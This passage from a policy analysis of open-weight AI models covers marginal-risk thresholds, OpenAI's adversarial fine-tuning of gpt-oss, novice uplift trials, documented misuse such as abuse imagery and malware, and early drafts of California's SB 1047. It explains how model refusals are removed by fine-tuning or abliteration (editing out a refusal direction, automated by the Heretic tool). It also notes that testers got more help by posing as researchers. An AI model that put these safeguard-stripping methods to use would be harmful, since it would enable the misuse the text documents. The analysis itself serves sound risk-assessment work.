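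The testers got these results without modifying K3. The model already had this hacking ability when it was released, so a regulator who banned it because someone could retrain it would be responding to a real danger but attributing it to the wrong cause.

### When small increases add up

K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is moderate, and the next open model's lead over K3 may be too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large total, even if each increase seems acceptable.

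Suppose that a regulator permits any release that adds no more than 10% to the existing risk, and that five developers in turn release models that each add exactly 10% to the risk left by the last. If the risk starts at 100, it rises to 110, 121, 133, 146 and finally 161, since

1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61.

All five releases passed, and the total risk has risen by 61%. The regulator never approved an increase that large and might well have refused one if a single developer had proposed it.

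*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a "boiling frog" problem, in which risk grows across the industry without anyone detecting it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls developers' practice of comparing each open release with their previous one "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

Percentages can also hide how much harm is at stake. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, and recommends stating increases in absolute terms. It also says the right baseline is unclear. A developer might compare its model with a world that has no AI, with its competitors' models or with its own earlier ones. If developers include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may behave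 recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Developers do measure added risk against baselines that move. Google DeepMind formally allows itself to justify deploying a model by how little risk it adds relative to competitors, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which marked the company down for it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a marginal-risk test to Beam, the company's first open-weight model, released in November. Reflection AI rated Beam "Limited" in biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control, meaning that it doesn't materially expand the threat relative to comparable open models. An identical model would have been less likely to get that rating a year earlier, before GLM-5.2 and K3 were available for comparison.

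A regulator could instead fix the baseline, say at the models available on 1 January 2026, and limit the total increase since then. With a limit of 25%, the first two releases in the example would pass and the third would fail. But a fixed baseline makes refusing one release look more effective than it is. Blocking the fifth model would stop the risk from rising from 146 to 161, but it would not bring the risk back to 100, because nobody can recall the first four. A regulator therefore needs to know the increase from each release to judge what a refusal would prevent, and the total increase to notice how much risk a series of approvals is adding.

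### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

The fullest published attempt to measure marginal risk before an open release concerns gpt-oss, a pair of models that OpenAI released in August 2025. The company concentrated on the larger model, which has about 120 billion weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI began by training that model to be as dangerous as the company could make it.

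They imagined an attacker with expert knowledge of machine learning and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who nevertheless could not train a comparable model from scratch. This is a much stronger opponent than one who spends $80 restoring a filtered protein model. The team then proceeded in stages:

1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. Its scores on general tests held up.
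2. For biology, they trained a copy to search the web while working through problems. The training material included public and in-house biology questions, as well as laboratory procedures into which another OpenAI model had inserted mistakes for gpt-oss to find.
3. For hacking, they trained a copy on 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which a player has to break into a program to find a hidden piece of text.
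4. They compared the results with three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with o3, one of OpenAI's own closed models. For biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public one.

On OpenAI's four main biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by a single point on one and trailed it on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but mostly by small margins. It roughly matched Kimi K2 at recalling practical know-how and slightly beat DeepSeek R1 at spotting errors in procedures. Its only clear lead over the other open models was on questions that experts had written from unpublished experience about why real laboratory procedures had failed. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped to run four further tests. On average, the retrained model scored about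 as well as o3 on these and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

Retraining barely improved the model's hacking. It scored below o3 on every test, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but probably not on a live network, where each failure might raise an alarm.

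OpenAI had also roughly halved the text from several biology datasets before training gpt-oss. This made no visible difference. The model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* worked better and was much more thorough.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before releasing the model. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune it to reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help in making known biological threats. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach that level. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model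 already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

The team retrained gpt-oss but not the rival open models, which might also have improved, so the comparison made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. Other flaws made it look less dangerous. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and most of the tests substituted harmless questions for dangerous ones. Nor did anyone check what a person could do with the retrained model. The testers worked for the company that wanted to release gpt-oss and had written the threshold.

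An open model that only equals o3 may still pose more risk, because OpenAI can monitor how people use o3. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which GLM's developer Z.ai helped to write, argues that closed models can tolerate a higher threshold because safeguards and restricted access reduce some of the risk. Testers should therefore react to warning signs sooner when the weights will be public. Wallace and colleagues caution that a series of open releases could reach "High" capability without an obvious jump in any one release.

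Even so, this is roughly how a risk-threshold rule would work. Under the modifiability rule, the first stage would have been enough to ban the model, because it showed that someone could remove the refusals. OpenAI also asked how much the altered model added to an attacker's means, and in 2025 it probably added little.

### Beginners with and without AI

To find out what a person can do with a model's help, which the model's test scores don't measure, researchers give some people access to the model, withhold it from others and compare the two groups. They call the difference uplift.

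RAND, an American research institute, and OpenAI each published an early study in 2024. As Kapoor and colleagues report, both found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in getting the information needed for a biological attack. These studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models several generations behind today's and covered only planning and finding information, not laboratory work.

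*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of how much AI models help novices. The study recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned them at random to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

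Three of the five tasks formed the core of the process: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better in other ways. About 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also split the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Combining all the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered a beginner's chances or more than doubled them.

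So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect an effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. So it is good evidence that the models of summer 2025 did not give beginners a virologist's skills, but weak evidence that they made no difference. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, probably because watching someone handle cells helps people learn to do it. The models also often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, which beginners would have had trouble noticing.

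A second trial, published the same month, used only computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten people without scientific training alternated between using AI and using the internet alone. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each under one of the two conditions. The beginners were 4.16 times more accurate with AI than with the internet alone, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting relevant information despite the models' safeguards.

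On three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, beginners with AI beat experts who used only the internet. The comparison was not quite fair, because the experts had at most 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than when beginners were using them, so people who learn to use them better may gain more. The fourfold figure warrants caution because the sample was small, a few participants found some of the questions online, and some had tested models before.

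The two trials are compatible. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both, infers that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. That makes the need for laboratory skill an obstacle for now, as most of the biologists Ng consulted had expected, but it does not protect against hacking.

Neither trial used a modified open model. The laboratory trial comes close, since a closed model without its filters behaves much like an open one without its refusals. But its models date from mid-2025, and anyone can now download K3, which is probably more capable than the models the beginners used. No one has yet published a comparable laboratory trial of such a model.

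The beginners also differed from the people governments worry about most. A trained virologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, which Hong and colleagues suggest is one reason AI helps scientists more than beginners. A malicious expert might therefore gain more from a model, or might gain nothing because they already know the material. A trial with students can't show which is true.

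A trial of this size also cannot detect rare successes. If none of the 77 people with AI had completed the core tasks, the true success rate could still have been nearly 4%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, almost 400 of 10,000 people who tried would succeed. Fewer would succeed in a real attack, because the trial left out some of the hardest parts, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Researchers can measure the average effect on volunteers fairly well, but one person far from average might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

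### The months between closed and open models

Closed models give some idea of what open ones will soon be able to do. Casper and colleagues cite older estimates that the best open models lag closed ones by 6 to 12 months. In July 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues put the gap at 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. The latest estimate for hacking is still the AI Security Institute's, at 4 to 7 months.

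Whether K3 has closed the gap with the leading closed models depends on the test. On a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93.5%, between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (92.6%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (94.1%). But on the hardest part of ExploitBench, K3 scored zero, while the leading closed models succeeded about half the time.

When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, defenders have some months to prepare before anyone can download a model that matches it. In that time, a software company can use the closed model to find and fix flaws in its products. Anzen Research, a little-known group that audits models, calls this period an "adaptation buffer" and says that strong open models shorten it.

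The lag is also roughly how long a closed developer's safeguards can keep an ability from attackers. Suppose a closed model released on 1 January can reliably carry out the whole attack on the hospital, but its developer blocks every request to do so. If the lag is 4 to 7 months, anyone will be able to get a model with the same ability and no working block between May and August. In the simulated network, the closed models that finished in six or seven of ten attempts were already public in July 2026, so open models should match them by February 2027 at the latest. GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym suggests that open models may have matched them sooner.

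Both interpretations are correct, and which one matters more depends on how fast defenders can act. Four months may be plenty for a browser company, but it is not much better than no notice for a hospital with old equipment that its manufacturer no longer updates.

The estimates measure time from the release of a closed model, but the leading developers have stronger models they have not released. Defenders with early access to those models have more time to prepare. Everyone else may not know what is coming, and they cannot find out by testing the models now on sale. Casper and colleagues noted that closed developers had already reported approaching critical risk thresholds, and inferred that open models could soon cross them.

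The cost of hardware may delay some attackers a little longer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore expects misuse of the largest open models to come mostly from well-resourced groups. The cost would rule out many lone criminals at first, but not a state or a large gang.

A shrinking gap also complicates comparisons with closed models. An open model gives access to people whom closed developers turn away, including both the gang with the stolen password and the security staff at Hugging Face. That access becomes more valuable as the model improves, but the model adds no ability that closed models lack, whether it is months behind them or has fully caught up.

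## What open models have been used for, harmful and beneficial

The record of what people have done with open models is much less complete than the evidence from hacking tests and uplift trials about what they could do. The best-documented harm is sexual imagery of children and of real adults, which people make with altered image models. For malware and terrorism, there are a few confirmed cases and many unconfirmed claims. People also download open models for ordinary purposes millions of times a month, but hardly anyone has measured how much they benefit.

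### Sexual imagery of children and of real adults

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity whose analysts search for child sexual abuse material online and assess what the public reports. In 2025 they judged 8,029 AI-generated images and videos to show realistic child sexual abuse, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). They recorded 3,443 AI-generated videos that year, compared with 13 in 2024. They put 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of the material made without AI, as Euronews' *Infinite violations* (2026) reports. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

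These are counts of what analysts found, and nobody knows how much exists. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* cautions that the total depends on where analysts look and what the public sends them, so a 260-fold rise in recorded videos doesn't mean offenders made 260 times as many. Offenders probably did make more, though, since open video models became much more widely available in 2025.

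IWF's totals don't separate open models from closed ones, but Casper and colleagues, citing IWF and other research, say that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse imagery. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) explains that perpetrators prefer these models because they run offline on the perpetrators' own devices, where there is little opportunity to moderate them.

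Modification is central to this harm. Offenders can fine-tune an image model on photographs of real abuse, which victimises the children in them again. IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) also covers low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that needs little computing power and produces a small add-on file, leaving the original model unchanged. People can trade these files separately and use them with the same image model that an illustrator uses. Supporters of the modifiability rule fear this sequence of events.

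The best evidence on images of adults comes from *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), an investigation of Hugging Face by the European non-profit AI Forensics. The researchers tested nine of the site's most popular image-editing Spaces, which are pages where visitors can use a model without downloading it. Seven readily turned a picture of a clothed woman into a topless one. This did not require bypassing any safeguards, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). The researchers then set up Spaces that looked like editing tools but produced no images, and recorded more than 1,000 requests in a week. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests (about 60% of all requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. The researchers also report that 6.7% targeted a minor.

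The sample probably overstates how common such requests are among users of open image models. People who want ordinary photo edits have many other apps, so unmoderated Spaces are likely to attract people whom other services refuse. The investigation is still valuable because it recorded what people asked for, which nobody can do for a privately run copy of a model. It also shows that some misuse of open models passes through a company's servers. Hugging Face, or whoever set up each Space, could have filtered the requests, but only 3% of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited showed any evidence of moderation.

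When a site removes such models, users may just upload them elsewhere. After pressure from payment processors, Civitai, another model-sharing site, banned models made to depict real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in July 2025 that users had reuploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

Closed models can cause the same harm if their developers allow it. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised pictures of real women and post them on the social network X. After an international outcry, xAI restricted the feature. The developer of an open image model can't restrict copies people have already downloaded.

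### Models with their refusals removed

Language models have become easier to alter since 2024, when Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal workings can determine whether it refuses a request. To remove refusals, a person compares the model's internal signals on harmful and harmless requests, finds the pattern associated with refusing, and edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern. This method, called *abliteration*, requires no further training.

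A free program called Heretic now automates abliteration. According to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, the user types two lines of instructions and may wait only a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said the job used to need a senior data scientist but now needs only a $400 laptop. A laptop like that can only be enough for small models. Abliteration gets harder as models grow, although people have done it to Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights.

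Researchers and journalists have counted the altered models on Hugging Face in several ways. *Michigan Public* gives the figure that has drawn the most attention, over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026) used a slightly wider set of labels in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Two academic studies, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), give larger figures.

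| Source | Date | Count | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | August 2025 | Over 11,000 | Models a program identified from their links to known uncensored models and harmful datasets |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | October 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories used to study safety-modified models |
| Casper | November 2025 | About 7,000 | Models fine-tuned to lack safeguards, which a simple search can find |
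| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Abliterated models only |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic |

These totals don't show whether the number rose or fell between 2025 and 2026, because each source counted a different set of models. The tenfold growth since 2024 is also hard to interpret, because abliteration was new that year and people had previously removed refusals by fine-tuning. NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, found that abliterated models now outnumber those altered in other ways, so abliteration has probably replaced older methods as well as attracting more people. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss alone.

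Altered models are a small share of those on Hugging Face. Gomes puts the number of public models there in 2025 at more than two million, so even 11,000 altered models would be about half of one percent. But file counts are a poor measure of use, since one altered model may have more users than a thousand others combined.

There is better evidence that the altered models do what their makers intend. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, modified models complied with far more unsafe requests than ordinary models, which complied with an average of 19.2%. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article published by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, reports a test of 27 models by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism. The two models without safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism.

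NCITE (2026) demonstrated such models to members of Congress in April. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress, and it gave suggestions in under three seconds. The demonstration was good evidence that the models answer readily, but it did not test whether the answers would help a kidnapper.

The people who make and use these models also describe lawful purposes for them. Schwartz says the models help to catch criminals and research computer security, and an NCITE researcher says police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals "turns a model into an answering machine". He argues that criminals use AI models because the models are tools.

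Hugging Face comes close to judging models by their purpose. Its policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for that. In October 2026 the company removed an abliterated version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber". Another from the same uploader stayed up under a plainer name. A third, from a different uploader, also stayed up, although the uploader described it as built for offensive cybersecurity and its makers claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it treated the models differently.

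### Malware, fraud and terrorism

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported malware called LameHug that used an open model during an attack. Ukrainian officials had received the malware attached to emails that appeared to come from a ministry. Once running, it sent written descriptions of tasks to Qwen 2.5-Coder, an open programming model from Alibaba. The model returned commands for collecting information about the computer and copying documents, and the malware ran them. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

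LameHug, the best-known case of this kind, offers little support for the modifiability rule. The attackers apparently used the ordinary Qwen model without retraining it. Listing files and describing a computer are routine tasks, so there was no obvious reason for the model to refuse, and a competent hacker could have written the commands in advance. The malware also reached Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, so a company could block the requests. Investigators could identify the model because the malware contained its name and the instructions sent to it.

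Other criminals appear to use altered models more directly. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* cites earlier research finding that cybercriminals increasingly run uncensored models behind malicious services, where the seller operates the model and customers pay for access. Such services could let people use very large models without the hardware to run them. *Guardrails Under Test* warns that somebody in a permissive country could offer a leading model through such a service with its refusals removed.

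Outsiders can only occasionally observe models on private servers. *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (Vicens, January 2026) reported that researchers had found thousands of servers running open models outside the security controls of the large AI platforms. Hundreds of the models had no safeguards. The researchers could see these servers because the owners had left them exposed to the internet, which a careful criminal would avoid. An exposed server also endangers its owner, since hackers can take it over and use the model for spam or fraud.

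Most of the other reports are anecdotes. Alice reported that someone on a cybercrime forum who wanted to use AI for scam calls was advised to try Heretic. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, reported that someone in a chat room that supported Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. A claim in a chat room is weak evidence that the person did the research or got a correct answer.

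The largest collection of terrorism cases is Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker. *Guardrails Under Test* says the tracker contains more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, involving at least 11 different tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. These figures cover AI in general, so they don't show how many cases involved open models. The deaths might also have happened if the attackers had not had AI.

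Researchers disagree about how attractive open models are to terrorists. Sceptics argue that terrorists have usually chosen cheap, simple and accessible technology, and that AI mainly makes their existing work more efficient. *Guardrails Under Test* accepts most of this, but argues that an altered model on a private computer is also cheap, simple and accessible, and that nobody can watch its user. This is a reason to expect more terrorists to adopt such models, though it isn't evidence that many have.

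People sometimes mistake tests of whether models agree to help for evidence of how models have been used. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that three in five of more than 130 models failed Tech Against Terrorism's safety test. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. In an earlier test of 27 models, the safest were Anthropic's closed Claude and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi. Testers got help with 42% of their requests when they said they were researchers, and 17% when they stated a harmful purpose. People can therefore talk closed models into helping too, but the developers may notice the conversation afterwards.

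### Gaps in the record

The most detailed accounts of AI-assisted crime concern closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November 2025 it reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets. The attackers' requests had passed through Anthropic's servers, so the company could describe the campaigns in detail and close the attackers' accounts.

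When people run a model on their own computer, no company receives their requests. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), a survey of the risks, includes lack of oversight as one of its main concerns. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that tracking misuse depends on users being open about how they use the models, and criminals will not volunteer the information. Investigators who seize a phishing email or a piece of malware often can't tell which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it. Prosecutions provide some evidence, but they concern conduct from months or years earlier.

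The effect on the figures is easy to see in a simple calculation:

recorded cases = actual cases × share that somebody detects and traces to a model

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are 40 recorded cases of serious misuse for closed models and two for open ones. If developers detect one in five cases on closed models, the true number is 200. If investigators trace one in 100 cases on private copies of open models, the true number for open models is also 200, but if they trace one in ten, it is 20. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the recorded totals can't show which kind of model criminals use more.

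Removed safeguards on open models are easier to count than bypassed safeguards on closed ones. Anyone can search Hugging Face for altered open models, but outsiders can't count how often people have tricked a closed model into helping them unless the developer publishes the number. Comparing thousands of altered models with a handful of published incidents at closed developers can therefore make open models look worse than they are.

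Özcan and colleagues point out that nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models by mid-2025, and warn against treating this as evidence of safety. They are right about future models, since a model released next year may be able to do things that no earlier one could. For models already in use, however, the absence of catastrophic misuse is some evidence of safety. Without logs, a great deal of fraud and harassment could go unnoticed, but people would notice an engineered pandemic or the collapse of a power grid even if they couldn't identify the model involved.

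Sexual imagery is better documented than other misuse partly because offenders share the images, and analysts can find them without knowing who made them or how. With a bomb plot or a break-in, the advice a model gave may never leave the user's computer. The known cases therefore don't show whether sexual imagery is the largest harm from open models or only the easiest to see.

### Evidence of benefits

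The evidence of benefits has a similar weakness, because developers can't see useful work done on private computers either. Good data exist on how often people download and alter open models, but few exist on what people achieve with them.

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and developers have made more than 200,000 derivative models from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. Casper and colleagues report over three million downloads a month for the larger gpt-oss model. Download counts indicate interest, but they include people who try a model once and automated systems that fetch the same file repeatedly. The Just Security article also says downloads alone do not translate into products or revenue.

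The evidence on cost savings is weaker. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open models, so they looked at related fields. A European Commission study put the value of open science at €65–95 billion a year for the EU, and another study estimated that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. These figures may not apply to open models, because firms can run ordinary software on computers they already have but may need expensive processors to run a capable model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) claims that open models can be much cheaper in the long term but gives no figures.

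Industry makes the same claim more confidently. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance says open models lower AI costs for companies in many industries. The software firms it represents have a stake in the answer, as do the companies that signed the industry letter of July 2026. Their claim is plausible, since businesses would be unlikely to run their own models if they found that doing so cost more and worked no better. But it doesn't measure how much a ban would cost.

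NTIA observes that users of open models can avoid sharing data with third parties, which follows from running the model on their own machines. For the same reason, the model can keep working when the internet fails. *Brookings* adds that sending data to a distant server and back may take tens of milliseconds, which is too long for a vehicle or a rescue drone. It is unknown how many users have such needs and how many merely find local models convenient.

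Research that requires access to weights is easy to document because the researchers publish it. Casper and colleagues cite independent safety research that became possible when DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the most capable of its time. The discovery behind abliteration also depended on access to models' internal signals. Researchers learned from it how refusals work, and Heretic's users gained a way to remove them. Arditi told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn" about the altered models that followed. A developer could instead give selected researchers private access, but it would then control who could look for flaws in its model.

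In defensive security, the main example is still Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in. *Brookings* identifies the commercial models that refused to help as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then used a copy of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed to run faster, so the defenders themselves relied on a derivative model. This is one well-documented success, and nobody publishes figures on how often such successes occur.

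Open models also let smaller companies compete without training a model from scratch. *Brookings* argues that a closed provider will build only a few products around its own model, whereas anyone can build around an open one. The 200,000 Qwen derivatives show that many people adapt models, but not how many of those people have started a business or forced a larger company to lower its prices.

Open models might help countries that have little computing power, a shortage that is well documented. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud regions in 39 countries, only 30 of which offered the processors that AI models need. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's computing performance in large AI clusters, and China has about 15%. Most other countries can't train a leading model, but they can download a small one, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to their own language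 or laws. The largest open models help them less, since few institutions in a poor country could afford the 64 processors that Kimi K3 needs.

### Who would bear the cost of a ban

If only the United States banned the release of capable open models, people elsewhere would still have Chinese ones. American developers whose business is publishing models, such as Reflection AI, would lose first. American start-ups and universities could keep building on foreign models unless a separate rule banned those too. *Just Security* argues that such a ban would not slow China and would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese technology.

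A worldwide ban on release would mostly harm those who can neither train a model nor pay for a closed one indefinitely. *Just Security* expects most governments, universities and public-interest institutions to be in that position. They would keep the models they had already downloaded, as would criminals, so the harm would grow gradually as those models fell further behind newer ones.

Gomes adds that a restriction can push people towards tools that are harder to supervise. Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI services their employers had forbidden. The survey shows that people often ignore bans at work, but it doesn't measure how many would obtain a model that a government had banned.

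### Concentration of power

Supporters of open models most fear that a ban would leave a few companies and states in control of the technology. Weidmann objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what closed models may say, and argues that keeping unrestricted models from all but the powerful would make the present distribution of power permanent. *Brookings* warns that a few dominant companies could influence regulators to keep out competitors.

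The developer of a closed model can withdraw it. *Guardrails Under Test* counts this as a safety advantage and gives Anthropic's Fable 5 as an example of a model whose developer can cut off access if a government sees a security risk. But a government could also have access cut off for a foreign hospital, a newspaper or a political opponent. Someone who already has a copy of an open model doesn't depend on the developer's permission or the government's restraint.

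Open models reduce this dependence but don't end it, because only a few organisations can afford to train a leading model, and they can stop publishing whenever they like. The most capable models are already closed. According to *Media Monitor*, the top eight on a leaderboard kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis were all closed in October 2026. A ban would widen an existing inequality.

The argument from power also contains a conflict. *Guardrails Under Test* warns that a handful of people with a laptop can now assemble capabilities that once required an intelligence service, and can challenge much larger organisations, including states. A democratic movement facing a repressive government might welcome that, but so would a terrorist group, and a developer that publishes its weights can't give the ability to one and withhold it from the other. Whether the spread of power is a benefit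 therefore depends on whether one fears a government or company with too much control more than an unrestrained small group.

### Leaving less capable models unrestricted

Özcan and colleagues answer the case against restriction by proposing that openness vary with a model's risk. They found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. Size is an imperfect guide to ability, but models that differ this much in size probably don't need the same rule. A regulator could restrict the few most capable models and leave the rest unrestricted.

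Much of the benefit would remain if only the largest open models were banned. A small model can help with letters and homework, process a clinic's records on the clinic's own computer, or serve speakers of a language that large companies neglect. Poorer countries would lose relatively little, since they have trouble running the largest models. Researchers could still study the inner workings of small models.

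The losses would fall on people who need the strongest models. Security staff with only a weak model may be unable to handle an attacker who has a leading one, and some research requires models close to the most capable. A company limited to publishing older models could not compete with the leading closed models. The restriction would also do little to ease fears about the concentration of power, because it would keep closed the models that confer the most power. A fixed threshold would cover a growing share of useful models as technology improved, so regulators would have to keep deciding which abilities had become ordinary.

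A threshold based on general capability would also miss the best-documented harm, sexual images of real people, because someone can make them with an image model that runs on a laptop and can't write malware or explain a virus. This is one reason for separate laws against abuse-image generators.

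## Attempts to write the rule into AI law, 2024 to 2026

Legislators have come close to adopting the modifiability rule only once, in an early draft of SB 1047, the California bill that Ng and Howard opposed. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024 and amended it several times before both houses passed it in August as the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The amendments mostly made things easier for people who publish or modify weights. Later American, European and British measures have relied on testing, purpose or disclosure, and several leave it unclear who is responsible for a copy that someone else has modified.

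### The early wording of SB 1047

The March 2024 version covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), or that would probably perform about as well as such a model. Before training one, the developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis written for a hearing that April, lists the harms that made a capability hazardous:

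- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own, in a way that would be criminal if a human did it;
- other threats of comparable severity.

The developer also had to count capabilities that would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model. Trained refusals would therefore not have helped the developer meet this test. Filtering the training data would have helped only if experts could not restore what the filtering removed.

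A developer who failed the test could still release the model unless an "unreasonable risk" remained that someone would use it, or a derivative, to cause one of the listed harms. The developer also had to adopt safeguards, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. A developer who passed could certify the result under penalty of perjury and avoid most of the bill's other duties. Howard's objection that no developer can rule out every harmful use therefore applies to this exemption rather than to the bar on release, which already used a risk threshold.

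The distinction protected open models less than it might seem. A model could lose the exemption merely because experts might be able to modify it. Its developer would then have had to keep reviewing the model's safeguards, as far as was reasonably necessary to ensure that users could not remove or bypass them, and nobody knows how to ensure that once the weights are public. The draft therefore came very close to the modifiability rule, although no clause in it banned open models.

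The March text included a test of marginal risk. A harm counted only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The test compared each release with a world that had no models of that size, which is a stricter baseline than the one many developers now use. A company could not defend its release by pointing out that a rival had already published an equally dangerous model, because the rival's model was covered too. Developers also could not pass the test with a series of releases that each added a little risk to the last.

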